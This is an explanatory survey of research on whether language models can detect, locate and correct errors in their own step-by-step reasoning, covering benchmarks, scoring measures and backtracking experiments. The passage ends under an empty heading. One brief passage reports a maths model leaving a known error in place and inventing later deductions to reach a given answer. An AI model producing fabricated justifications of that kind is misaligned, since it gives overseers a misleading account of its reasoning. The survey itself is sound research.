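# Finding versus fixing errors in language model reasoning

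## Detecting, locating and correcting an error: three separate tasks

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. Since about 2022, researchers and users have prompted these models to write out their working before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. This often raises accuracy on problems that take several steps, and it lets people inspect the working. When an answer is wrong, a person can find the mistake in the working and start again from there. Since 2023, researchers have been studying whether a model can do the same.

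Finding and fixing errors in reasoning involves three tasks. Detection means judging whether an answer or its reasoning is wrong, without saying where. Localization means identifying the step where the first error occurs. Correction means producing a right answer, or sound reasoning, after a wrong one. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and much of the early confusion about "self-correction" came from measuring all three with a single number.

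### A trace with one bad step

A reasoning trace is the written sequence of steps that a model produces on the way to an answer. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, print a short one by PaLM 2, a Google model of that year. The task was to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. In paraphrase, the trace goes like this:

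- Thought 1 lists the first letters: h for hypochlorite, p for ponderosa and phone, c for credulity.
- Thought 2 puts credulity first and hypochlorite second, and leaves the order of the two p-words open.
- Thought 3 looks at the second letters of the p-words: o in ponderosa, h in phone.
- Thought 4 puts phone before ponderosa, then gives the whole order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. The word "hypochlorite" has dropped out.
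- Thought 5 gives the final answer: credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

A verdict on this trace would be a single word, "faulty". The location of the error is Thought 4. A correction would rewrite Thought 4 to include all four words and continue from there. One common way to get a correction is backtracking, which deletes the trace from the suspected step onward and generates a new continuation. Here backtracking keeps Thoughts 1 to 3, which contain no error. If a checker had named Thought 5 instead, the faulty Thought 4 would have stayed in, and the new continuation would have started from a list with a word missing. Naming Thought 2 would have been a less harmful mistake, since the only loss would have been Thoughts 2 and 3, which were correct.

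The experimenter decides what counts as one step. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 write each step in a separate call that ended at a line break, and they wrote their prompt examples with roughly one sentence per step so that errors could be located precisely. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 maths solutions. Models had divided their solutions into paragraphs so unevenly that the researchers had another model divide every solution again into logically complete steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, avoid dividing solutions afterwards by prompting for one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. The choice matters because an error can be located only to within a single step. Thought 4 contains two moves, a sound ordering of the p-words and then a faulty merge with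 the rest. If these were separate steps, the first error would be located at the merge rather than at Thought 4 as a whole.

### A wrong step and a wrong answer

The word-sorting trace contains a mistake but still reaches the right final answer, because Thought 5 puts "hypochlorite" back without comment. Tyen and colleagues label the trace and the final answer separately, so a trace can be marked wrong even when its answer is right.

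Other authors settle the matter by definition, and not always the same way. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, counts a solution as containing an error if its final answer differs from the reference answer, and on that definition the word-sorting trace has no error at all. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) takes the strict line. Let $V(s_i \mid P, H_{i-1})$ be 1 if step $s_i$ is right given the problem $P$ and the earlier steps $H_{i-1}$, and 0 otherwise. The correctness of a solution $S$ with $n$ steps is then

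$$\text{Correctness}(S \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i \mid P, H_{i-1}),$$

so one bad step makes the whole product zero, whatever the answer. In this notation the first error is the smallest $i$ for which $V$ is 0.

The two definitions often give different results on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had mathematicians read solutions by open models from 2024 that had reached the correct final answer. These solutions contained a wrong step in 3.5% of cases on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest set, drawn from olympiad-level competitions. Outside mathematics, Tyen and colleagues collected 45 logical-deduction traces with right answers, and at least 39 of them contain a mistake. Zheng and colleagues also found wrong answers with no identifiable wrong step, but in fewer than 1% of cases, and they discarded those solutions. Checking only the final answer therefore misses many reasoning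 errors, especially on harder problems.

### Why only the first error

Annotators usually stop at the first wrong step because people can agree on where the reasoning first went wrong much more easily than on whether later steps that follow from the mistake are also errors. Suppose Thought 5 had copied Thought 4 and answered "credulity, phone, ponderosa". It would follow from the step before it but still be false, so people could disagree about whether to count it as a second error. Zheng and colleagues give an algebraic example in which a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid rules to the wrong value for several lines.

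There are also practical reasons to stop labelling at the first mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of maths solutions so that they could compare feedback on each step with feedback on the final result. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback carry the same information. For a wrong one, both reveal that a mistake exists, but step feedback also gives the location of the first mistake. Labelling the steps after it would have given step feedback a larger advantage in the comparison and cost more.

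Some researchers label every step, so they need a rule for steps that follow a mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, mark any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict competition judge would. The checking prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the same rule. The rule affects only the labels after the first error, so the location of the first error stays the same.

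The first error is harder to locate in traces from reasoning models, which learn in training to write a long chain of thought, often with self-checks, before they answer. These traces contain many false starts that the model later takes back. The checking prompt in *OPV* (2025) treats a step as correct if a later step revises it accurately, so the first error may fall later in the trace, or there may be none. It is unclear how this rule applies to "hypochlorite", since Thought 5 restores the word without any mention that it was missing.

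### Scoring a checker

Two kinds of checker appear throughout this literature. A critic is a model prompted or trained to describe the faults in an output. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a trace rather than only the final answer, and experimenters usually locate the error at the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

The simplest measure is exact-match localization accuracy. For each trace the checker outputs either a step number or "no error", and it earns credit only if that output is identical to the annotators' label. For the word-sorting trace "4" scores and "5" does not, however close it looks. (ProcessBench counts steps from 0 and writes −1 for "no error", so there the same label would be 3.)

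Plain accuracy depends heavily on the mix of traces. If most of them are faulty, a checker gains by always finding fault. ProcessBench therefore reports an F1 score built from two accuracies. Let $a_f$ be the share of faulty traces on which the checker names the exact first error, and $a_c$ the share of correct traces that it passes as correct. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c},$$

the harmonic mean of the two. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula under the name "balanced F1".

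Suppose two checkers are tested on 100 traces, 80 faulty and 20 correct. The first flags every trace and, implausibly, names the right step in all 80 faulty ones. Its plain accuracy is 80%, but it raises a false alarm (marking a correct step or trace as wrong) on every correct trace, so its accuracy on correct traces, $a_c$, is 0 and its F1 is 0. The second locates the error in 48 of the 80 faulty traces and passes 12 of the 20 correct ones, so its accuracy on each group, its plain accuracy and its F1 are all 60%. An ordinary average of the accuracies on faulty and correct traces would give the first checker 50%, close to the second's 60%, which is why the mean has to be harmonic.

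Real models have come close to the first case. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, located the error in 44.4% of faulty solutions but accepted only 6.2% of correct ones, for an F1 of 10.9. The opposite tendency also lowers F1, though less severely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8.

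Tyen and colleagues also report an F1 score, but it differs from the ProcessBench measure. Theirs measures how well finding a mistake anywhere in a trace predicts a wrong final answer, and it weights each label by how often it occurs. Since 85% of their traces have wrong answers, flagging every trace gives a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 on the "wrong" label. The F1 for that label is then about 0.92 and the weighted score is 78 out of 100, whereas the same behaviour scores 0 on the ProcessBench measure.

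Neither exact-match accuracy nor $a_f$ shows how a checker failed on a faulty trace. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure that both score zero. The checker may accept every step, which is a failure of detection, or it may report an error but name the wrong step, which is a failure of localization alone.

### From one process to separate tasks

The earliest work did not separate these three tasks. Methods of 2023 such as Self-Refine, RCI and Reflexion ran a loop in which a model wrote a response, produced feedback on it, and used the feedback to refine the response. Early reports were encouraging. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace the appeal of the idea to a hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

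Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined where the gains came from. RCI and Reflexion had relied on an oracle, a source of true information supplied by the experimenter. The oracle compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop once the answer was right, so the model could not go on to change a correct answer. With the oracle, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Huang and colleagues then removed the oracle and let the model decide whether to change its answer, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4 fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell much further on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its first answer, but when it changed an answer, it more often turned a right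 one wrong than a wrong one right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

That diagnosis was plausible, but the accuracy of a whole loop cannot establish it, because a loop that fails to improve answers may have missed the errors or may have detected them but corrected them badly. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, notes that people generally treated self-correction as a single process. Her team split it into mistake finding and output correction and tested each separately. The best model they tested gave the correct mistake location for only 52.9% of traces, while PaLM 2 corrected a fair share of its own wrong answers once the experimenters gave it the true location. Tyen also points out that, in practice, someone may be able to spot a bad step without knowing the right answer.

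Separating these tasks helps people who supervise AI systems work out what outside help a model needs. A model that can correct a bad step but cannot find it needs a person or a tool to point out the step, and perhaps nothing more. The distinction also helps supervisors judge how far to trust a model's own report that its reasoning is sound.

Tyen and colleagues' mistake-finding task combines detection with localization, since the model must answer either "no mistake" or a step number. Lightman and colleagues observe that without an answer key, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. That seems right for a person reading a proof, but a solution can also be judged without locating a mistake, for example by solving the problem again and getting a different result. Samanta and colleagues accordingly treat verification, localization and correction as three components.

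Models can score lower at locating errors than at detecting them in the same solutions. Pandit and colleagues asked models to check 200 solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, released in 2025, reached a balanced F1 of 89.5 at judging whether a solution was entirely correct and 69.7 at locating the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. Part of this gap is inherent in the tasks, because a model that locates the first error has also detected that the solution is wrong, but it can detect that without locating the error.

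A model can correct more of its wrong answers than it detects. Li collected wrong answers by older models to grade-school problems and asked each model, in separate prompts, to say whether its solution was correct and to verify the solution and fix any errors. Claude 3 Haiku called only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect, but it reached the right answer on 43 of them when asked for a fix. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of 168 and fixed 45. Li suggests that some models repair errors by accident, re-solving the problem without recognising what was wrong. The study is small, and it tested correction only on solutions already known to be wrong, so it could not measure how often the same prompt would make a right answer wrong.

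## Tests on annotated traces: how often models find the first error

Most direct measurements of error localization come from test sets in which people have marked the first wrong step of each trace. Other models then try to identify that step. The models in this section are mostly chat models from 2023 and 2024, not reasoning models. Their scores are out of date, but the 2023 claim that models cannot find reasoning errors is based on such scores.

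### Two early sets of maths solutions

The largest set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It holds 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition maths problems. Annotators could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps are subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful, and labelling them separately meant the researchers could decide later how to count them. They preferred to label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high rating from their best checker at the time, because the checker must have misjudged at least one step in each. Labels on these solutions are informative for training, but the errors are probably harder to spot than those in a random sample.

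*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,999 labelled solutions to grade-school maths problems. A small maths model generated the solutions, at a setting that made roughly half of them wrong. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. The annotators also recorded why the first wrong step was wrong, so the researchers could test a model's explanation of the error as well as its choice of step.

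GPT-4-Turbo judged 91.8% of the flawed solutions to be wrong, but it identified the first wrong step in only 48.8% of them. It gave both the right step and the right reason in 46.3%. It therefore failed mostly at locating the error, and when it found the right step, it could nearly always explain what was wrong. It also rejected about three in ten of the correct solutions, so some of its success at detection may reflect a general tendency to call solutions wrong.

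### BIG-Bench Mistake: simple puzzles, low scores

Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake because they wanted traces from outside mathematics, with mistakes that nobody could reasonably dispute. It has 2,186 traces by PaLM 2 on five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets correctly (Dyck languages). They chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly and that a person could check without special knowledge.

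A program labelled most of the bracket traces because they follow a nearly fixed format. At least three people labelled each trace in the other four tasks. Their agreement on each task, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Tyen and colleagues then asked five models for the location of the first mistake, using three prompting methods:

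- In direct trace-level prompting, the model reads the whole trace and answers with a step number or "No".
- In direct step-level prompting, the model reads the trace up to one step and says whether that step is correct. The experimenters repeat this for every step and take the first "No" as the location.
- In chain-of-thought step-level prompting, the model also writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

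GPT-4 did best, with an overall accuracy of 52.87% when prompted directly about each step. Its accuracy was 39.80% when it read whole traces and 43.40% when it reasoned about each step. PaLM 2's best score was 24.65%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 14.78%. These scores are poor, and disputed labels cannot explain them, because untrained people hardly ever disagreed on these puzzles.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With written reasoning, GPT-4 gave the right location for 90.67% of the object-tracking traces but only 10.33% of the logical-deduction traces. Even in 2023, it was too strong to say that GPT-4 "cannot find errors", since it found nearly all of them on one of the five tasks.

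Checking step by step also lowered accuracy on traces without mistakes. More verdicts per trace give a model more chances to raise a false alarm. On the bracket task, GPT-4 passed 98.41% of error-free traces when it read them whole, but located only 7.37% of the errors. With direct step-level prompting, it located 40.81% of the errors and passed 78.57% of error-free traces. With written reasoning, it located slightly more errors, 43.91%, but passed only 13.79% of error-free traces.

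That last drop barely affects plain accuracy because so few of the traces are error-free. Plain accuracy goes from 17.06% to 44.33% to 41.00% across the three methods. Combining the two accuracies with the ProcessBench formula gives F1 scores of 13.7, 53.7 and 21.0, so written reasoning undid most of the gain from checking each step. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each task has only a few dozen error-free traces, and logical deduction has six.

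PaLM 2 had the opposite problem. When it read whole word-sorting traces, it almost always answered that there was no mistake, so it judged every error-free trace correctly but located one error in 266.

### ProcessBench: scores fall as problems get harder

Few people can check an olympiad solution as quickly as a word-sorting trace. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench (2024) mainly from hard problems. Of its 3,400 solutions, all generated by twelve open models, 400 are for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each are for problems from the harder sets MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

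The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance test, but they hesitated over solutions to problems they did not know how to solve, which slowed the work and lowered its quality. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which the models under test did not receive, and told them to still check every step of each model-written solution.

Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth joined until three labels matched. The researchers dropped any solution on which no three of the five experts agreed, and they discarded about 30% of all solutions during annotation. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 66.7% of the faulty grade-school solutions and 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions.

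Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but the finished sets are far from balanced. In Omni-MATH, 51.8% of the solutions with right final answers contained an error, so that set has 759 faulty solutions and 241 correct ones. Zheng and colleagues think this shows a limitation of training that rewards only the final answer.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of 2024, scored an F1 of 79.2 on the grade-school problems, 63.6 on MATH, 51.4 on OlympiadBench and 53.5 on Omni-MATH, for an average of 61.9. Between the grade-school problems and Omni-MATH, the share of errors it located fell from 70.0% to 45.2%, and the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 91.2% to 65.6%.

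Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, failed differently. It still passed 90.5% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, but it located only 28.2% of the errors.

The best ordinary open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 61.2, almost level with GPT-4o. However, its score comes from a majority vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o answered once. With one answer per problem, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 58.5. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from the same period, averaged 87.9.

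Training on mathematics did not make models better at checking it. The maths specialist Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct averaged 45.5, well below the general model of the same size and family. Zeng and colleagues had found something similar with older models. Several maths specialists scored close to zero on their test, but some could not follow the instructions at all, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could recognise a wrong step.

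### Finding and fixing the same errors

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures correction as well as error finding, unlike the last two test sets. Models were given four tasks on the same solutions, each with its own prompt. They had to say whether the solution contained an error, name the first wrong step, classify the error as one of nine types, and produce the right answer.

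GPT-4 created the errors by rewriting correct solutions from GSM8K and from MathQA, another set of maths word problems, so that each contained a single error of a chosen type. Reviewers read 180 of the 1,800 resulting cases and judged that 92.5% met the specification. The scores on the GSM8K half, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model | Error present | First wrong step | Error type | Right answer |
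|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 51.6 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4 | 84.9 | 64.0 | 34.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.7 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 21.7 | 35.9 | 9.0 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53.8 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 16.6 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 0.0 |

The two strongest models corrected errors more often than they located them. GLM-4, a Chinese commercial model, had the widest gap, at about 16 points. This is consistent with the 2023 view that models fix errors better than they find them, but the weaker models did not follow this pattern. Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2-7B located errors more often than they corrected them, and GPT-3.5 was slightly better at correcting errors than locating them on GSM8K and slightly worse on MathQA.

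Solving the problem afresh probably explains much of this pattern. GPT-4 could already solve nearly all grade-school problems, so its 88.3% need not involve any repair. LLaMA-2-7B had no such option. A high correction score on easy problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can mend faulty reasoning. (The paper's tables also disagree on whether the correction scores above came from prompts with or without worked examples.)

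How often Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 reported an error depended heavily on what else the prompt required. Gemini Pro reported an error in 21.7% of solutions when asked only whether there was one, and in 54.1% when also asked for the step. This is why its row shows more solutions with the right step named than solutions judged to contain an error. GPT-3.5 reported an error in 34.0% of solutions when it had to correct them and in 73.7% when it had to classify the error.

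Every solution in the main comparison contains an error, so the scores don't measure false alarms. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage in looking for errors it had made itself.

Li and colleagues also found that calculation errors were the hardest type. Averaged over the four prompts, GPT-4 reported an error in 68.1% of solutions with a calculation error, against 93.7% of all solutions. When the researchers cut some solutions off right after the wrong step, the commercial models became better at both detecting and correcting the error, so a fluent continuation seems to make a mistake harder to detect.

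### Letting the model see the reference solution

If models miss errors because they cannot solve the problem, giving them a correct solution should help a great deal. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this with six models, mostly from 2024, on 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems from a set called VtG and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. The prompt told the model that the solution contained a mistake, so the test measured whether models could locate an error, not whether they could detect that one existed.

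Each model worked under three conditions. In the first it received only the problem and the wrong solution, and in the second it also received the reference solution. In the third it used the reference solution to correct the wrong one, keeping its approach and changing only what was necessary, then compared the wrong solution with the corrected one to find the error. The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located.

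| Model | VtG: no help | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no help | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of step | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
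| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Except for the maths specialist in the last row, the models scored 4 to 15 points higher when given the reference solution. On the harder problems, though, they still misplaced at least half of the errors, so not knowing the answer explains only part of the difficulty.

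The corrected version usually added a few more points, and up to 12 for Llama 3 70B. Srivatsa and colleagues attribute this to how closely its steps match those of the wrong solution. A reference solution often takes another route or uses fewer steps. In one of their examples, the wrong solution has six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the reference solution has three steps and no unknown. Few lines of the two solutions correspond, so comparing them does not show where the error occurs. A corrected version that follows the same route as the wrong solution makes the error easier to find. LearnLM, which Google had trained to give feedback to students, gained almost nothing from the corrected version.

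Qwen2.5-Math did worse with help on the grade-school problems, although it could solve 83% of them by itself. When it wrote the corrected version, it often left the first error in place and invented later deductions to reach the known answer. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to being able to locate the error in someone else's solution.

The prompt probably lowered the scores by telling the models to write only the step number, which left them no room to work through the solution first. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, had their models write a critique of each paragraph. The results show that these models could not locate an error from two solutions side by side without written working, but they do not show how much better the same models would have done with it.

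### Other models' errors, disputed labels and arbitrary steps

Most of these tests give a model a trace it did not write. GPT-4 searched for PaLM 2's mistakes in BIG-Bench Mistake and for a small maths model's mistakes in MR-GSM8K. Self-correction requires a model to find its own mistakes, which may be harder because whatever misled it while it wrote the solution can mislead it again during the check. PaLM 2 did check its own traces, but Tyen and colleagues warn that its scores are probably biased because they selected the traces according to whether PaLM 2 got the answer right. Its low accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether a model's own errors are harder to find.

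Labels on difficult problems are also uncertain, because annotators often disagree about where the error is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of annotators reviewing 18 traces agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 85.9% of comparisons, but they chose the same step in only 43.4%. Where people agree this little, a model that matches the official label half the time may be doing about as well as another person would. Such disagreement does not explain the low scores on BIG-Bench Mistake, where people agreed almost perfectly.

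When annotators disagree, test-set builders mainly drop the disputed traces. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of logic and science problems, annotators who disagreed read each other's explanations before labelling again, and the builders still discarded about 15% of the data. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but removes the cases where the error is hardest to locate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions they discarded may include especially challenging problems, and that some labels they kept may still be wrong.

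The same kind of selection can produce high agreement figures. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, reports that two people agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. The sample included only traces that two language models had already labelled identically.

Step boundaries cause some of the disagreement. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, agreement rises from 43.4% to 64.3% if a choice one step away counts as a match. Dividing solutions into more steps also makes a random guess less likely to be right. This is partly why guessing succeeds 18.3% of the time on VtG, where solutions average six steps, and 9.5% on PRM800K, where they average thirteen. Accuracies on different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

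The sets define a wrong step differently. Zheng and colleagues can count a missing justification as an error. Zeng and colleagues count a step as wrong when it departs from the path to the right answer, and accept a step if the right answer can still be reached from it. Tyen and colleagues mark the step that dropped "hypochlorite" in the word-sorting trace as the first mistake, but an annotator following Zeng and colleagues' rule could accept it because PaLM 2 still reached the right answer.

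Labels for the first error also leave out any later errors. In *ProJudge* (2025), annotators labelled every step of solutions in several scientific subjects, and some solutions contain as many as eight wrong steps. The first wrong step may not be the one that caused the wrong answer, because a model can make a harmless mistake early and a serious one later. A checker that misses the harmless mistake but reports the serious one scores zero for that solution on a first-error test, although its report may be more useful to someone who wants to know why the answer is wrong.

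## Experiments that give the model the true error location

Low scores at locating errors support the first half of the 2023 claim, but not the second half, that a model can correct an error once it is given the error's location. To test the second half, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its own BIG-Bench Mistake traces, had it redo the work from there, and counted how many final answers changed.

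### The backtracking procedure

The procedure relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's writing. At temperature 0 the model always takes its likeliest continuation. At temperature 1 it draws a continuation at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. The steps are as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes a trace at temperature 0.
2. The experimenters look up the first mistake in the labels. If there is none, they leave the trace alone.
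3. They delete the faulty step and everything after it. PaLM 2 writes that step again at temperature 1, given the original prompt and the steps that remain.
4. The new step often came out identical to the old one, so PaLM 2 gets up to eight tries at producing a different one.
5. PaLM 2 writes the rest of the trace at temperature 0.

PaLM 2 never sees the deleted step, and the prompt contains no sign that anything went wrong.

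For comparison, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen location. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, separately for traces with originally wrong answers and those with originally right answers.

| Task | Average steps | True location, wrong answers | True location, right answers | Random location, wrong answers | Random location, right answers |
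|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | +23.53 | −11.11 | +11.76 | −15.56 |
| Object tracking | 5.4 | +43.92 | −6.67 | +20.39 | −6.67 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | +36.86 | −11.43 | +21.57 | −13.33 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | +18.04 | 0.00 | +10.59 | −8.89 |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | +18.06 | −6.82 | +5.16 | −15.91 |

On every task, the model corrected more wrong answers when given the true error location than when given a random one, from 1.7 times as many in arithmetic to 3.5 times as many in the bracket task. The bracket task has the longest traces, so a random location is rarely the faulty step. Location clearly matters, but the comparison with random locations somewhat overstates its value.

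The random-location baseline mixes attempts that had a fair chance of correcting the answer with attempts that had very little. The random choice could be "no mistakes", in which case the experimenters left the trace unchanged. If every option was equally likely, this happened to about one object-tracking trace in six. Adjusting for it would raise the random gain on that task from 20 points to about 24, still far below the 44-point gain from the true location. A random location could also fall after the real mistake, which then stayed in the trace.

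The losses on right answers are harder to compare, because the labels show whether a trace contains an error as well as where it is. PaLM 2 never reworked a mistake-free trace when given true locations, but it often did when given random ones. The rule that the new step must differ from the old one could then force it to replace a correct step. Part of the advantage of true locations in those columns therefore comes from error detection rather than localization.

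### When backtracking raises accuracy

Whether backtracking pays depends on how often the model was right beforehand. Let $a$ be its starting accuracy, $g$ the share of wrong answers that become right, and $l$ the share of right answers that become wrong. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,g - a\,l,$$

which is zero when

$$a^* = \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

Tyen and colleagues give two examples for object tracking, where $g$, the share of wrong answers corrected, is 0.4392 and $l$, the share of right answers lost, is 0.0667. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 22.0 points from repairs and loses 3.3, so it ends at 68.6%. A model that starts at 99% has almost nothing to repair, so it gains 0.4 points, loses 6.6 and ends at 92.8%. Gains and losses are equal at a starting accuracy of about 87%.

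On the other tasks, the break-even point is about 68% for word sorting, 73% for brackets and 76% for logical deduction. Arithmetic has no break-even point because PaLM 2 lost no right answers on that task. With random locations, the break-even points range from 25% for brackets to 75% for object tracking.

These losses with true locations can occur only when a trace contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, as the word-sorting trace does. Backtracking discards the steps that happened to reach the right answer, and the new continuation may reach a wrong one. If the experimenters had also checked the final answers and backtracked only when they were wrong, $l$ would have been zero, though the faulty reasoning would have remained.

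The break-even points are rough estimates. For object tracking, only 45 traces were initially right, and the 6.67% loss is three of them. The 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from about 1% to 18%, which puts break-even between about 71% and 97%.

The formula also treats $g$ and $l$ as fixed, although both probably change as a model improves. A model that is right 99% of the time may make few mistakes in the reasoning behind its right answers. If so, correction with the true labels would change almost none of those answers, and accuracy would not fall to 92.8%. The model's few wrong answers may also be the hardest to repair.

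### How accurate the location has to be

True error locations aren't available in ordinary use, so Tyen and colleagues simulated less reliable locators. To simulate 70% accuracy, they used the true location 70% of the time and otherwise drew a wrong one at random, matching how often each location occurred in the data. On most tasks, the gain on originally wrong answers already exceeded the loss on originally right ones at around 60–70% locator accuracy. The losses began to level off at about 65%.

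That range became a target for methods that locate errors, and few reached it in 2023. GPT-4 reached it on object tracking and logical deduction, but not overall. A small classifier that Tyen and colleagues trained to locate errors fell below it on every task.

The threshold is of limited use because the locator accuracy required depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Above the threshold, $g$ exceeds $l$, which by the formula is enough to improve a model that starts at 50%. A model that starts at 80% needs $g$ to be at least four times $l$ to avoid losing accuracy, and even with perfect locations only object tracking and arithmetic meet that condition. For a model that starts well below 50%, a poorer locator could be enough. Random locations, which were right far less than 60% of the time, already gave larger gains than losses on three of the five tasks.

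Li gives some evidence of how poor locations affect correction outside a simulation. Three models received hints drawn from their own attempts to locate their mistakes. With the hint, GPT-3.5 corrected 26 of its 168 wrong answers, against 45 without it. Claude 3 Haiku corrected 19 of 148, against 43. The paper's abstract states that location hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's chat model rose from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment did not test true locations, so it is not evidence that they are harmful.

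### Repair or a second attempt

In a 2023 paper by Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 left between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers uncorrected even when it was given the true error location. The paper's title says that models can correct errors given the location, and Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. For this model on these tasks, correcting mistakes was a bottleneck too.

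The procedure is deliberately simple. PaLM 2 got one new version of the faulty step and one continuation, with no explanation of what was wrong. The model could still make a new mistake later in the trace, and Tyen and colleagues left it to others to test a second round of backtracking. In arithmetic, at least 17 of the 255 wrong-answer traces had no labelled mistake, so the procedure left them unchanged. Better methods could probably repair more traces, so the repair rates are best read as a lower bound.

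It is also doubtful that the successes are corrections in the usual sense. Samanta and colleagues call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct prefix takes only the abilities that the model used to write the trace. This seems to describe the experiment accurately. PaLM 2 never saw the old step, so it could not have understood what was wrong with it. The experimenters located the error, and by requiring the new step to differ from the old one, they ruled out the one continuation they knew to be bad.

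Knowing the error location can greatly improve a model's accuracy even if the model has no skill at repair. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, regardless of the earlier steps. A fresh attempt is entirely right with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the first five steps are known to be correct, the model has only five left to get right, so the probability rises to $0.9^5$, or about 59%, even though the model is no better at any single step.

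Two comparisons would distinguish between these explanations. The first would take the same wrong traces and have the model start again from the question, using the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates). If restarting repaired as many answers as giving the location did, the location would add little to a second attempt. The second would test whether the model can use knowledge of what went wrong, by keeping the correct steps before the error in both conditions and showing the model the faulty step in only one. Tyen and colleagues ran neither comparison. Their random baseline is not a substitute for either, because resuming from a random location usually keeps part of the trace and often keeps the error.

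Whether the model repaired the old reasoning or wrote new reasoning from a good starting point matters for the claim that models can robustly correct their errors and only struggle to find them. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants more right answers.

### Resuming against restarting

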